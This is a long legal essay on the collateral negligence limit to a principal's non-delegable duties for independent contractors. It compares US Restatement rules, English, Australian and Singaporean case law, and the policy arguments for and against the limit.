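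The court in New York took a much narrower view in February 2026. A dealer in prefabricated sheds had hired a haulage firm to deliver a 14-by-20-foot shed that needed a special permit for oversized loads. As the driver passed through roadworks in the village of Malone, the side of the shed struck a construction worker. The trial judge thought moving such a load was inherently dangerous and refused to dismiss the claim against the dealer.

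Justice Powers (2026), writing for four of the five judges in *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC*, reversed him. The worker alleged that the driver had not watched where he was going and had crossed into the next lane. Any driver who does that endangers others, even in "the smallest sedan", so the negligence was not special to hauling sheds. This is the reasoning behind the collateral negligence limit, but the majority used it to decide that the dealer had no non-delegable duty in the first place.

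The majority also reasoned, less convincingly, that moving the shed was not inherently dangerous because it posed no significant risk if the driver took reasonable care. Giant logs on a truck are also safe enough if properly anchored, yet under the comment on section 416 the principal is still liable when the trucker fails to anchor them. If a duty arose only from work that is dangerous however careful everyone is, it would no longer cover most of the precautions in sections 416 and 427.

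The comparison with the sedan also has a weakness, because a small car that strays slightly over a line may miss a worker whom a 14-foot shed would hit. The driver's lapse was ordinary, but the width of the load, which was the reason for the permit, made that lapse more dangerous. The majority answered that the permit rules set a standard of care for the operator and do not make the activity inherently dangerous.

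Justice Fisher dissented from the decision Powers wrote and would have let a jury consider the whole situation. She noted that the shed was wider than its trailer, and that the flags were clipped on although the regulations required them to be on staffs at the corners of the load. To her this looked like a failure to secure the logs. She cited *Wright v. Tudor City Twelfth Unit*, the case about the rubber mats, to argue that New York courts look at the circumstances of the work, not the objects involved. Cleaning a mat on a sidewalk may therefore be inherently dangerous even though carrying gravel over hilly, unpaved roads may not be.

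The dissent's best argument is about the flags. Unlike watching the road, which is a precaution for every driver, putting flags on the corners of a shed is a precaution for wide loads, and the overhanging edge struck the worker. The majority replied that the worker had mainly complained about the driver's inattention. If so, the dealer may have won partly because of how the worker's lawyers framed the claim.

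### What did the third Restatement do with section 426?

The American Law Institute has been replacing the second Restatement in stages. The first volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2010) supersedes the comparable provisions of the older work, and a second volume, from 2012, covers people who hire independent contractors. In 2025 the Institute's members approved a further draft for the third Restatement, with four sections on non-delegable duties. These cover the effect of such a duty, the definition of an independent contractor, duties involving physical harm and duties involving other kinds of harm. None of the section headings refers to collateral negligence. Lawyers may already cite the draft as the Institute's position, although the official text has not been published yet.

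A missing heading is weak evidence that the Institute wanted to abolish the limit. Section 58 of the 2012 volume, which Powers quoted, suggests another explanation. It makes a principal liable for a contractor's abnormally dangerous activity only when that activity causes harm "within the scope of liability". Scope of liability is the Institute's newer name for proximate cause, the requirement that a defendant is liable only for harm sufficiently connected with the wrong. This requirement already excludes some unconnected accidents, so a separate section to exclude them is less necessary.

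Powers treated section 58 as a later statement of the rule in section 427, but the two differ. Section 58 covers "abnormally dangerous" activity, which the Institute defines as activity that is not in common use and that creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Section 427 requires only a special danger. The majority's strict test for the shed seems to come from the newer definition.

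If other courts made the same substitution, principals would owe fewer non-delegable duties, and collateral negligence would seldom come up. That would be a large change. Pryor (2011), an associate reporter for the third Restatement, wrote in *Peculiar Risk in American Tort Law* that liability for peculiar risks had remained well accepted in the United States through thirty years of extensive tort reform.

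A new Restatement does not repeal state law. New Mexico's courts used section 426 in *Broome* and *Otero*, and those decisions remain precedents there until the state's courts or legislature change the rule.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it?

In principle, the jury usually decides whether negligence is collateral. Apodaca took this from a 1985 California decision, which treated both collateral negligence and peculiar risk as questions of fact. New York juries likewise decide whether work is inherently dangerous, unless the evidence reasonably allows only one answer.

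In practice, judges decide many of these cases themselves. The plaintiff in *Schmidlin* never got a verdict, the construction worker lost his claim against the shed dealer before trial, and the judge in *Otero* ruled for the customer as a matter of law. A judge also decided *Smith v. Lucky Stores* without a jury. The Maryland manhole opinion is hard to classify, because Salmon wrote that a jury could find the danger foreseeable but rejected the Commission's collateral negligence argument outright.

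The burden of proof is less clear. In *Ek v. Herrington*, a federal case about a log truck, the trial court's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* required the plaintiffs to overcome the general rule that a principal is not liable. In New York, a principal who asks for dismissal before trial has the initial burden. According to Powers, the shed dealer first had to produce evidence that the work was not inherently dangerous, and only then did the worker have to show that there was an issue for trial.

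Both of these rules concern the duty, not the limit. Neither New Mexico opinion assigns the burden of proving whether negligence was collateral. If the limit is an exception to an exception, as Apodaca called it, the principal should presumably have to prove it, since the principal relies on it. But if collateral negligence falls outside the principal's duty, the plaintiff should have to prove that the negligence fell within that duty. Who bears the burden could decide a case like *Broome* if neither side had good evidence about where painters usually leave their drop cloths.

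## How far does the limit reach in England and the Commonwealth today?

English judges have no equivalent of section 426, so they rely on a few phrases in leading judgments, most of them about duties to protect people such as employees, patients and schoolchildren. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court made one of these phrases part of its test for protective duties. The older cases about roads and dangerous work also recognise the limit. But courts in England, Australia and Singapore have since narrowed or abolished some of the duties in those cases, so the limit now matters in fewer situations.

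### An employer's system and a foreman's lapse

In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English* (1938), the House of Lords held that an employer has a personal duty to provide a safe system of work. The claim was about another employee's negligence. An employer would normally be vicariously liable for that, but at that time the doctrine of common employment barred such claims when the injured person was a fellow employee. The Lords avoided this bar by treating the failure to provide a safe system as the employer's own negligence. Lord Macmillan said that a mine owner without technical knowledge would have to act through somebody else, but would still be responsible if that person, however competent, did not perform the duty.

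Lord Wright limited the employer's duty in a passage that Lord Sumption quoted in the UK Supreme Court. An employer does not breach it merely because a fellow employee misuses proper equipment, somebody briefly fails to keep equipment in order, or there is "a casual departure from the system of working". The limit applies only if these lapses amount to the "casual negligence" of managers, foremen or other employees.

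Suppose a quarry hauls stone with a winch, and the operator must wait for a bell before starting it. If the manager never installed a bell, the employer has not provided a safe system. If there is a bell but the operator once starts the winch without waiting and crushes a colleague's hand, that looks like a casual departure from that system. If operators ignore the bell every day and the foreman lets them, the quarry's real system is to work without a bell, and the employer should be liable.

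This distinction fits the reason for the duty. In *Kondis v State Transport Authority* (1984), an Australian case, Justice Mason explained that employees must accept and rely on the employer's judgment about premises, equipment and the system of work. A colleague's momentary lapse has less to do with that judgment. But how long a failure lasts is a poor guide by itself, because a machine left unguarded for one morning can still injure someone badly. Lord Wright's condition also leaves the court to decide which lapses are casual.

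In 1938 the limit could defeat an injured employee's whole claim against the employer, because common employment also blocked vicarious liability. Parliament abolished common employment in 1948, and an employer is now vicariously liable for most of the slips Lord Wright had in mind, casual or not. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging and Reclamation Co Ltd* (1987), the House of Lords settled that the personal duty also covers negligence by independent contractors. The limit therefore matters in workplace cases today mainly when the careless person works for a contractor.

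### Negligence in the treatment itself

Judges in the hospital cases took a similar approach. In *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), which concerned a hospital radiographer's negligence, Lord Greene said that the court must first determine the extent of the obligation the hospital assumed, and that the hospital cannot then escape liability by showing that it employed someone else to carry it out. A judge who follows this order settles the duty before looking at the accident, a step missing from Lindley's definition.

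Lord Denning took the same view of a hospital's duty in *Cassidy*, where he contrasted collateral acts with negligence "in the treatment itself", which the hospital had a duty to provide. The patient complained about treatment, so Lord Denning did not have to decide where treatment ends. The other two judges relied on ordinary vicarious liability. Lord Sumption pointed out in 2013 that Lord Denning's remarks, though influential, had never been part of the binding reasoning in an English case.

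A visiting consultant is plainly negligent in the treatment if he prescribes ten times the right dose, and plainly negligent only collaterally if he reverses into a patient's car on his way home. The case is harder if he puts a cup of hot tea on a patient's bedside tray while he reads her chart, and knocks it over her. Spilling tea is not treatment, but if the hospital has undertaken to look after someone who cannot get out of bed, keeping scalding drinks away from her is arguably part of that undertaking. Lord Greene's question about the extent of the obligation is more helpful here than Lord Denning's word "treatment".

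### The test in the swimming case

The UK Supreme Court adopted the principle behind these two judgments in the case of the girl who suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson. Lord Sumption put the highway and hazard cases to one side and listed five features of the others:

1. The claimant is a child or a patient, or for some other reason is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
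2. A relationship that existed before the negligence places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and the court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty personally, through employees or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the contractor is exercising the defendant's custody or care of the claimant for that purpose.
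5. The contractor has been negligent in performing that very function, and not in some collateral respect.

Lord Sumption thought the main problem in this area was stopping the exception from "eating up the rule", and he meant the five features to keep non-delegable duties exceptional. Lady Hale agreed with the list but warned lawyers not to read it like a statute.

On the facts the girl's lawyers pleaded, the case met all five. The lessons took place in school hours, at a pool the school had chosen, and were part of the teaching the school had to provide. The school had delegated the teaching and supervision, with as much control over the children as the lessons required, to Beryl Stopford, and through her to the swimming teacher and probably the lifeguard. The alleged negligence occurred in teaching and supervising the lesson, so it was not collateral. Lady Hale said that keeping children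 safe is an essential part of any swimming lesson, and that this is what a lifeguard is for.

### Did the school hand over the function at all?

The fourth and fifth features are easy to confuse because a school escapes liability if either is missing. A court applies the fourth by looking at what the school gave the contractor to do, and the fifth by looking at what the contractor did wrong.

Lord Sumption's examples of accidents for which a school would not be liable concern what the school had undertaken or handed over. He mentioned bus drivers, and the theatres, zoos and museums that pupils visit with school staff during school hours. A bus driver who falls asleep at the wheel is negligent in the job he was there to do, so his negligence is hardly collateral to it. The school is still not liable, because it did not give him control over the children. Lady Hale added that the answer might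 be different if the school had undertaken to provide transport and had put the pupils in the driver's charge instead of a teacher's.

Lord Sumption explained three earlier decisions in a similar way:

- In *Myton v Woods*, an education authority was not liable for the negligence of a taxi firm that drove children to and from school. The authority had to arrange and pay for the transport but had no duty to carry the children itself.
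- In *A (A Child) v Ministry of Defence*, the Ministry was not liable for a hospital with which it had contracted to treat soldiers and their families. It had arranged the treatment without undertaking to provide it.
- In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust*, a hospital was not liable for a laboratory that it had asked to analyse a tissue sample, because the patient was not in the hospital's care.

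On this explanation, the kind of mistake the taxi driver, the hospital or the laboratory made did not matter. A defendant who undertook only to find a suitable contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence, whether the contractor diagnosed the wrong disease or dropped a tray.

The order of these two questions can matter a good deal to a school. If the school never delegated one of its own functions, it is not liable under this kind of duty for anything the contractor does. If it did delegate one, it is not liable for a collateral act but remains liable for the contractor's other mistakes in the work. In either case, it could still be liable for its own negligence, for example in choosing the contractor.

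### What would be collateral to a swimming lesson?

Neither Lord Sumption nor Lady Hale gave an example of a contractor who took over a school's function and was then negligent only in a collateral respect. A fairly clear example would be a swimming teacher who drives home after the lesson and knocks down a pupil on the pavement outside. By then the class teacher has taken the pupils back into her charge, and the bad driving is unrelated to teaching them to swim.

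The school should probably be liable if a pupil trips over a bag that the swimming teacher left beside the pool, though this case is harder. The teacher's mistake looks rather like that of the workman in *Padbury* who left a tool on a window sill. But her job includes supervising children as they walk about on a wet floor, and keeping the poolside clear is an ordinary part of that supervision.

The result could also depend on how much of the school's role the contractor took over. Suppose a pupil complains of a headache, the swimming teacher gives her a tablet from her own handbag, and the pupil has a severe allergic reaction. The school would say it hired the teacher to teach swimming, not to give out medicine. Lord Sumption supports this to some extent, because he said the school had delegated its control only as far as the lessons required. The pupil would reply that anyone in charge of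 thirty children has to decide what to do when one of them feels ill. Her argument seems slightly better, because the teacher could give her the tablet only while she was in the teacher's care.

The limit is probably narrower for protective duties than for dangerous work. The shopkeeper who hired the roofer had a duty to protect passers-by only from falling slates, whereas a school has a duty to protect its pupils from a whole class of risks while they are in its care. A contractor who carelessly injures a child while looking after them has usually also failed at the job they were hired to do.

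A narrow reading of the "very function" in the fifth feature, as no more than giving instruction in swimming, is still open to a court but would fit badly with Lord Sumption's reasons for recognising the duty. He observed that until fairly recently a school's own staff would have done most of the work now given to contractors, and the authority would have been vicariously liable for them. He therefore thought a limited non-delegable duty would not greatly increase an authority's liability in the long run. If every slip outside the instruction itself were collateral, a pupil would lose much of the earlier protection merely because the school had outsourced the lesson.

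### Roads and dangerous work in England

In *Salsbury v Woodland*, the Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether a contractor's negligence was collateral, because the householder who hired him owed no special duty. The contractor was felling a tree in the front garden and brought telephone wires down across the road. The court held that the work was not especially dangerous and refused to recognise a special duty for all work near a highway, so the householder was not liable for the contractor's negligence.

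Chief Justice Gleeson quoted part of Lord Justice Widgery's judgment in that case when the High Court of Australia decided *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007). Widgery said that the true highway cases, such as *Holliday v National Telephone Company*, involved work in a highway that would have been a public nuisance (an unlawful interference with people's use of the road) if a statute had not authorised it. The statute allowed the principal to have the work done, but the principal still had a duty to see that somebody took care to protect passers-by. The English Court of Appeal cited Widgery's explanation in *Rowe v Herman* (1997), so this duty has survived in England.

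An older edition of Halsbury's Laws of England applied the limit to highway work. A highway authority was not liable if a contractor's workman carelessly left a tool lying in the road, but it was liable if he filled a trench badly, broke a gas main while digging or left heaps of soil unguarded, because digging up the soil and handling it safely were "an essential part of the work". This is close to Rigby's definition and usefully adds the word "essential". The tool example is less helpful because it resembles the hypothetical pickaxe in *Penny*.

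In the High Court of Australia, Justice Callinan doubted whether even the early cases fitted the rule. In *Pickard v Smith* (1861), the tenant of railway refreshment rooms had coal delivered through an opening in the station platform. The coal merchant's men did not guard the hole properly, and a passenger fell in. Callinan could not see why this negligence did not count as casual or collateral. The likely answer is that nobody could deliver the coal without opening a hole where passengers walked, so a fall was the obvious danger of the delivery. If one of the men had dropped a sack on a passenger's foot at the other end of the platform, the tenant would have had a much better argument.

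Callinan also pointed out that in *Holliday* the telephone company's foreman was supervising the plumber and another of its employees was physically helping him. In Callinan's view, the company was in breach of duty through its own part in the work, as well as through its use of dangerous materials and tools. This simpler explanation of the result weakens *Holliday* as evidence about collateral negligence, although the English Court of Appeal did decide the case by reference to that concept.

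Away from the highway, an English principal may still owe a non-delegable duty for exceptionally dangerous work. The main authority is *Honeywill and Stein Ltd v Larkin Brothers* (1934), which the Singapore High Court's *Ng Huat Seng v Munib Mohammad Madni* (2016) discusses in detail. A photographer lit magnesium powder to take pictures inside a cinema and set up his camera too close to a curtain, which caught fire. The English Court of Appeal held the company that ordered the photographs liable to the cinema's owners. The photographer was careless in how he did the job, but fire was the danger that made the job hazardous.

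The Court of Appeal greatly reduced the scope of *Honeywill* in *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese*. Welders were working on part of a recycling plant that contained combustible material. They were supposed to wet the area down and watch for smouldering fires, but did not take the necessary precautions, and a fire caused extensive damage. Their employer was insolvent, so the claimants sued the firm that had hired it. The court thought *Honeywill* so unsatisfactory that it confined the non-delegable duty to activities that are "exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions are taken". It treated the activity as welding, not as welding near unwetted combustible material. The claimants lost because they accepted that welding alone was not dangerous enough.

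The court had a good reason for leaving the missing precautions out of the description. Driving is extremely dangerous if the driver never looks at the road, but that should not impose a non-delegable duty on a passenger who hires a taxi. But the court's description also left out the combustible material, which was a feature of the workplace and not a lapse by the welders. The firm could have known about it before hiring anybody. A court could have described the activity as welding among combustible material and still treated the failure to wet the material as the breach.

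The collateral negligence limit raises the same difficulty about describing the risk, but the English court met it when deciding whether there was a duty at all. If a court describes the work narrowly at that stage, there will usually be no non-delegable duty for the limit to restrict. In *Holliday*, for example, the passer-by would now find it hard to show that soldering is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. The claim would probably have to depend on the work being in a highway.

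### Debris from a house in Singapore

The Singapore High Court followed *Biffa* in a dispute between neighbours. The owners of a house on a slope hired a licensed builder to demolish it and build another. The neighbouring house stood two metres below the building site, and the building lines of the two houses were only six metres apart. In September 2011, debris fell onto the boundary wall and into the neighbouring property, where it broke windows and damaged air-conditioning units. The trial judge assessed the cost of repairs at $136,796 and found the builder negligent, but held that the owners were not liable.

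The neighbours argued that demolition was exceptionally dangerous when the houses were so close together and one stood above the other. Judicial Commissioner See Kee Oon rejected the argument because these facts did not make demolition dangerous "in its intrinsic nature". He gave the example of a taxi driver who speeds through a school zone. A court could treat the speed as part of what makes the activity dangerous, or as the driver's breach of duty. He thought that keeping the category of exceptionally dangerous work very narrow would reduce this problem. Singapore's Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal in March 2017, according to an editorial note on the Singapore High Court judgment.

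If the owners had owed their neighbours a non-delegable duty, they could hardly have called the accident collateral, because falling debris is the obvious danger of demolishing a house on higher ground. The neighbours lost because the court considered demolition in general rather than this particular demolition. This seems a harsh application of the taxi example, since the slope and the distance between the houses, unlike a driver's speed, did not depend on anyone's carelessness. An American court applying section 416 of the Restatement could have considered whether the owners should have recognised a special danger at this site.

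### A broken pit cover in Sydney

Australia has gone further for roads and abolished the non-delegable duty. Leichhardt council had hired Roan Constructions to rebuild a footpath in Sydney. The contract required Roan to lay carpet or artificial grass over the disturbed ground so that people could still reach the shops. Roan's workers laid carpet over a telecommunications pit with a broken cover. One evening in April 2001, the carpet gave way under Leslie Montgomery, who fell into the pit and injured his knee.

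Montgomery settled with Roan for $50,000 and continued his claim against the council. The trial judge awarded him another $264,450.75 without finding the council itself careless. The New South Wales Court of Appeal upheld the award because the council owed a non-delegable duty, subject to the usual exception for casual or collateral negligence. Justice Kirby inferred that the Court of Appeal had treated the workers' mistake as outside that exception, as the English court had treated the heap of soil in *Penny*.

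All five judges in the High Court of Australia allowed the council's appeal. They held that a road authority owes road users only a duty to take reasonable care itself. Hiring a reputable contractor does not by itself fulfil that duty, since the authority may also have to check the contractor's plans or supervise the work. But if the authority takes reasonable care in all this, it is not liable just because one of the contractor's workers is careless. The judges sent the case back so that the lower court could consider Montgomery's claim that the council had been negligent too.

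The limit was one of Callinan's reasons for abolishing the duty. He thought it "exceedingly difficult" to identify casual or collateral negligence, and used the accident as an example. Gleeson had described the laying of the carpet as "an apparently low-level and singular act of carelessness". Callinan said someone using the language of Halsbury's could just as well call it casual or collateral. Kirby agreed that the qualification to the duty was indeterminate and that the duty would lead to costly litigation.

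On the facts, though, the Court of Appeal had the better view of the limit. The danger of rebuilding a footpath while people are using it is that someone will trip or fall into something. The carpet was supposed to give them a clean way across, but it hid the danger because it lay over a broken cover. The mistake closely resembles that of the Maryland workers who replaced a manhole cover badly, and both are part of the risk that gives rise to the duty. It does not matter that the mistake was small or happened only once. Otherwise, a principal would be liable for a contractor's bad habits but not for a single lapse by a normally careful worker.

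Callinan's complaint about uncertainty is still fair, because two experienced judges could describe a central danger of the work as if it were collateral. But an unclear limit does not necessarily justify abolishing the whole duty. The court could have defined the limit more carefully, or said that leaving a hidden hole in a footpath is never collateral to rebuilding the footpath.

The other judges relied more on objections to the duty itself. Gleeson thought that a duty to ensure that no worker is ever careless is impossible to perform. That is true if a court reads the duty literally, but, as Gleeson recognised, the same objection applies to a hospital's duty for its surgeons. The more natural meaning is that the principal must pay if the contractor is careless. Gleeson replied that judges should then admit that they are making exceptions to the rule about independent contractors, and explain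 which ones they allow and why.

Kirby reasoned that roads differ from hospitals and schools because a school knows who its pupils are and controls much of what they do, whereas a road authority cannot know in advance who will use the road. He accepted that road users depend on the authority, but not to the special degree that patients and pupils depend on those who look after them. He also noted that the council had required Roan to carry $10 million of public liability insurance. A pedestrian in Montgomery's position therefore had less need of a second defendant than a pupil injured by an uninsured sole trader.

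Justice Hayne, whose result Gleeson and Justice Crennan did not dispute, objected that the highway duty came from the law of public nuisance, which Australian courts no longer applied separately to road authorities. He also quoted Glanville Williams, who thought the highway rule was arbitrary because driving is almost the greatest danger anyone can create on a highway, yet a person who posts a letter is not liable for the driver of the post van. A supporter of the rule could answer that posting a letter adds almost nothing to the ordinary dangers of traffic, while digging up a footpath creates a new danger.

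After this decision, the limit no longer affects an Australian claim against a road authority for a contractor's negligence. The council's liability is the same whether the contractor's worker leaves a tool on the footpath or covers an open pit with carpet. In either case the injured person can claim against the contractor, but must prove that the council itself was careless to recover from it as well.

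English highway authorities have a statutory duty to maintain the highway, and cannot defend a claim merely by showing that they arranged for a competent person to do the work. In *Lewis v British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a provincial ministry had to ensure that its contractor took reasonable care when removing dangerous rocks beside a highway. Gleeson, in the High Court of Australia, said the Canadian court attached importance to a statute that required the ministry to direct the work. Where such a duty survives, a road authority still has a reason to argue that a contractor's mistake was collateral.

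In Australia, the collateral negligence argument now arises mainly in cases about employers, hospitals, schools and other bodies that look after people. Since the 2026 decision about a priest's abuse of a child, an institution can no longer rely on the harm being deliberate, so it has more reason to dispute whether the wrong was connected to the care it had undertaken to provide.

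## Is the limit justified, or does it only restate what the duty covers?

Justice Callinan wanted to abolish the Australian highway duty partly because he thought collateral negligence was so hard to identify. But a rule that is hard to apply can still be fair. It is also unclear whether the limit is a separate rule, since a principal who owes a duty about one danger has arguably not breached it when a different danger injures somebody.

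### Why should liability stop short of the whole job?

The main argument for the limit is that liability should end where the reason for it ends. In *Hammond Ranch Corporation v Dodson* (1940), one of the cases Smith collected, a ranch company hired a pilot to spray its fields with poison. He circled over the plaintiff's pasture without shutting off the spray, and the company was liable. Anyone who orders aerial spraying can expect some of the poison to land next door. If the pilot had instead driven into the plaintiff's gate on his way home, the accident would have had nothing to do with the risks of spraying, since a contractor hired to plough the fields could have done the same.

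This argument works only if a court can identify the reason for the duty, and Glanville Williams doubted that it could. Murphy's *The Liability Bases of Common Law Non-Delegable Duties* quotes his remark that the cases were "decided on no rational grounds" and depended on whether the judge liked the language of non-delegable duty. If he was right, the duty has no underlying reason that a court could use to set its limits. His criticism seems too harsh on cases about poison or molten metal, where the principal's order plainly exposed strangers to danger. It is fairer to English law as a whole, which has imposed a special duty for soldering in a street but not for felling a tree beside one.

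A principal can also do more about the dangers of the work than about every slip a worker might make. According to Witting (2006), in *Breach of the Non-Delegable Duty*, the contract in *Bower v Peate* required the builder to shore up the neighbour's house. The owner was still liable, but the agreement shows that a principal who knows of a danger can specify the precaution, as well as pay for it and send someone to check. He could hardly write a clause for every careless act, such as a labourer leaving the neighbour's gate open and letting the dog out.

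Smith similarly argued that if a principal's liability is supposed to match the foreseeable burdens of dangerous work, it is "obviously unjust" to make the principal pay when a contractor does the work in an unorthodox way.

The argument is stronger about precautions than about cost. A principal who cannot guard against a particular slip can still insure against slips in general, because an insurer needs to know only how often they happen. Smith himself thought that a filling station should pay when an attendant slams a door and the broken glass cuts a customer, because such accidents are "as inevitable as the imposition of taxes". Contractors' workers cause the same kind of accident. A defender of the limit would probably reply that a contractor already pays for these accidents and includes the cost in its price, so the principal bears it indirectly. But that reply fails if the contractor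 is uninsured, because it can then charge less and leave its victims with part of the cost.

Without the limit, long jobs would also be a problem, because most include something dangerous. Suppose a homeowner has her house renovated over a year, and one afternoon a crane lifts roof beams over the street. Because of that lift, she could be liable for a plumber who floods the cellar next door six months later. Her liability would also depend on how she arranged the contracts. If she hired a separate firm for the crane, she would owe the special duty only for the lift, but if one firm did everything, she would be liable for its carelessness all year. The neighbours face the same dangers either way, so the contracts would be a poor reason to treat her differently.

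### Vague lines, unequal victims and outsourcing

Smith quoted Harper, an American writer on tort law, as saying that the distinction between collateral and other negligence "is a shadowy one at best". But the scope-of-employment rule for employees is vague too. The American Law Institute's 1933 Restatement of Agency listed nine matters for courts to consider when applying it. In a Missouri case of the same year, the defendant's lawyers cited thirty-two decisions on the rule, and the plaintiff's lawyers cited more than fifty the other way.

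The vagueness probably does more harm in contractor cases than in employment cases. An employee's ordinary slip at work nearly always falls within the scope of employment, and the difficult cases involve detours, pranks and assaults. With a contractor, lawyers can argue about whether the duty covers even an ordinary slip, such as a dropped hammer, an unguarded hole or a misplaced piece of carpet.

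A second objection is that the limit treats victims of equal carelessness differently. In *Callahan v. Salt Lake City* (1912), a paving contractor raised an embankment some distance from the area he was paving, and it harmed the plaintiff. The principal was not liable. Smith thought this sound, because the embankment was there only because of the contractor's own method. But the plaintiff was no better off, and the contractor no more careful, than if an embankment beside the paving had caused the harm.

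A defender of the limit can say that the principal's order exposed one of these victims to a special danger but not the other. This is convincing when the dangers are plainly different, such as those from a roofer's slates and from his driving. It is much less convincing when courts distinguish a paint bucket hanging beside a sign from one on its way to the top of a building, because in both cases the principal's order put paint above people's heads.

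The limit can also make a claim harder to prove. Witting quotes the legal scholar Jane Swanton, who suggested that courts may have created some non-delegable duties because victims could not easily discover whose negligence had injured them. An injured patient naturally turns to the hospital that engaged everyone involved. If that is one reason for the duty, the limit partly defeats that purpose, because a court must know what somebody did before it can decide whether the negligence was collateral. A patient who wakes from an operation with a burn may not know whether an outside surgeon misused an instrument or spilled his coffee. A court could largely meet this objection by making the hospital prove that the negligence was collateral.

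The broadest objection is that a business can reduce its liability by outsourcing. A shop that employs its own drivers, cleaners and fitters is liable for their ordinary carelessness at work. If it uses contractors, it is liable only when it owes a non-delegable duty, and the limit reduces even that liability. Morgan, in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, thinks there is "undoubtedly a case" for vicarious liability for independent contractors, now that businesses and public bodies outsource so many of their functions. Under such a rule, the shop would presumably be liable for a contractor's carelessness anywhere in the job, and the collateral negligence limit would have little effect.

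Morgan's point is a stronger objection to the general rule than to the limit. If courts abolished only the limit, the shop would still not be liable for a contractor whose work placed no special duty on the shop. The change would help a cyclist knocked down by a roofer who had been working above a busy pavement, but not one knocked down by a roofer who had been mending a shed. An objection to outsourcing gives no reason to treat these two cyclists differently.

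The outsourcing objection is probably stronger for schools and hospitals, because the pupil or patient depends on the institution in the same way whoever it sends to do the job. Profit does not explain the difference because, as Witting points out, these institutions do not necessarily make any.

### How does the limit compare with scope of employment?

Smith concluded that collateral negligence serves much the same purpose for contractors as scope of employment does for employees. Each marks the point at which the person who ordered the work stops being liable. Both are necessary because no instruction covers everything a worker has to do to carry it out. Smith gave the example of a driver told to cover a particular mile at forty miles an hour, who must also speed up and slow down without being told to. A court has to decide which acts of this kind count as part of the job.

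Smith noted in a footnote that a court could turn one test into the other by treating the contractor's workers as the principal's own employees, but only for the dangerous operation, and then asking whether the careless act fell within the scope of that employment. Few cases had suggested this, and he did not expect it to change the results much. But the restriction to the dangerous operation makes the principal's liability much narrower than an ordinary employer's.

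To see the difference, suppose a firm sells acid in drums, and an American court accepts that carrying the drums creates a peculiar risk of spills and burns. The delivery driver might be the firm's employee or work for an independent haulier. In the table, the driver was careless and the firm was not.

| What happens | Is the firm liable if it employs the driver? | Is the firm liable if a haulier employs the driver? |
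|---|---|---|
| A badly strapped drum falls off and burns a pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| The driver looks at his phone and hits a cyclist, but no acid escapes | Yes | No |
| The driver looks at his phone and crashes, and acid burns a cyclist | Yes | Arguable |
| The driver makes a short detour for lunch and hits a parked car | Probably | No |
| The driver takes the truck to the beach for the afternoon and hits a parked car there | Probably not | No |

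The second row is the ordinary case and shows why an employer's liability is usually wider. According to Witting, a court dealing with vicarious liability begins with what the employer authorised the employee to do. The firm employs the driver to drive, so it is liable when he drives badly. When a haulier does the work, the court begins instead with the danger that created the firm's duty. That danger is the acid, which played no part in the cyclist's injury.

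The Alabama court made this comparison itself in *Drennen Co. v. Jordan*, the spilled whitewash case, when it said the store would "perhaps" have been liable if the workman had been its own servant.

The third row is harder because both dangers contributed to the injury. The haulier would argue that any driver can crash while looking at a phone, and the firm would adopt that argument. The cyclist would reply that most crashes do not burn people with acid, and that a firm that sends acid along a public road should expect some of the trucks to crash. The cyclist seems to have the better argument, since the risk of such a burn is what made the delivery dangerous. But the New York court in the oversized-shed case might well have preferred the haulier's.

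Negligence while travelling to or from a job is not always collateral either. In *Mullins v. Siegel-Cooper Co.* (1904), men carting materials to a building site drove across the sidewalk and damaged it, and the damage caused the plaintiff's injury. Smith listed the case among those supporting a principal's liability for acts within the fair scope of a hazardous operation. The result makes sense if heavy carts on a sidewalk were a normal danger of the building work. Liability would be harder to defend if a driver had run over a pedestrian three streets away.

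A non-delegable duty can also reach further than vicarious liability. Witting gives the example of a hospital that is responsible for a senior medical student who helps without pay. A defendant can breach the duty even if no worker was careless. In *General Cleaning Contractors Ltd v Christmas* (1953), the House of Lords held a firm liable to one of its window cleaners because it had not provided a safe system of work. The firm had not told its cleaners to test the windows first, and had apparently not considered supplying wedges to stop the windows from closing. The claim did not depend on a colleague's negligence, so the firm had no negligent act that it could argue was collateral.

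New South Wales has partly merged the two kinds of liability by statute. Under section 5Q of its Civil Liability Act 2002, a court determines the extent of liability for breach of a non-delegable duty as if the principal were vicariously liable for negligence "in connection with the performance of the work or task". These words refer to the task, not its special danger, so read literally they could cover the haulier's careless driving. But they apply only when the principal has breached a non-delegable duty, and the acid firm could still argue that its duty concerned the acid and that it had not breached that duty.

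### Does the limit add anything to the duty?

If that argument is right, the firm does not need a separate rule about collateral negligence. Its duty is to see that someone takes care to keep the acid from hurting people. A driver who hits a cyclist without spilling any acid does not put the firm in breach of that duty. The general rule then protects the firm, as it would if the truck had been carrying bread.

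Witting's article can support this view, although he lists the limit among the differences between non-delegable duties and vicarious liability. He calls liability under a non-delegable duty "bounded" because it does not extend to collateral negligence. Elsewhere he writes that a principal is liable for all failures within the scope of the obligation, and that this scope determines the extent of liability. If both statements are right, "collateral" only means that the negligence falls outside the scope of the obligation.

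Murphy's 2007 reply to Witting does not discuss collateral negligence, but one of its examples shows how a court can decide a case without that concept. In *Cook v Square D Ltd* (1992), an employee was injured at a dangerous workplace in Saudi Arabia, 8,000 miles from his employer. The English Court of Appeal held that the employer was not responsible for every daily event there. The main question was whether the employer had acted reasonably in setting up, operating and monitoring a safe system of work. The court could therefore exclude a passing hazard by defining the duty, without deciding whether anyone's negligence was casual.

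The example also shows a danger in defining the duty by what a reasonable employer should have done. That test comes close to asking whether the employer was careless, while a non-delegable duty is supposed to cover a contractor's carelessness even when the employer was careful. A court that abandons the limit still has to preserve the rest of the duty.

English law treats the limit both as part of the duty and as a separate rule. The UK Supreme Court included it in the test for protective duties, while Halsbury's Laws of England presents it as a limit on non-delegable duties that already exist. The two approaches should usually give the same result. A school's duty would need an exception if it required the school to see that nobody is ever careless near its pupils, but not if it only required the school to see that whoever teaches them to swim does so carefully.

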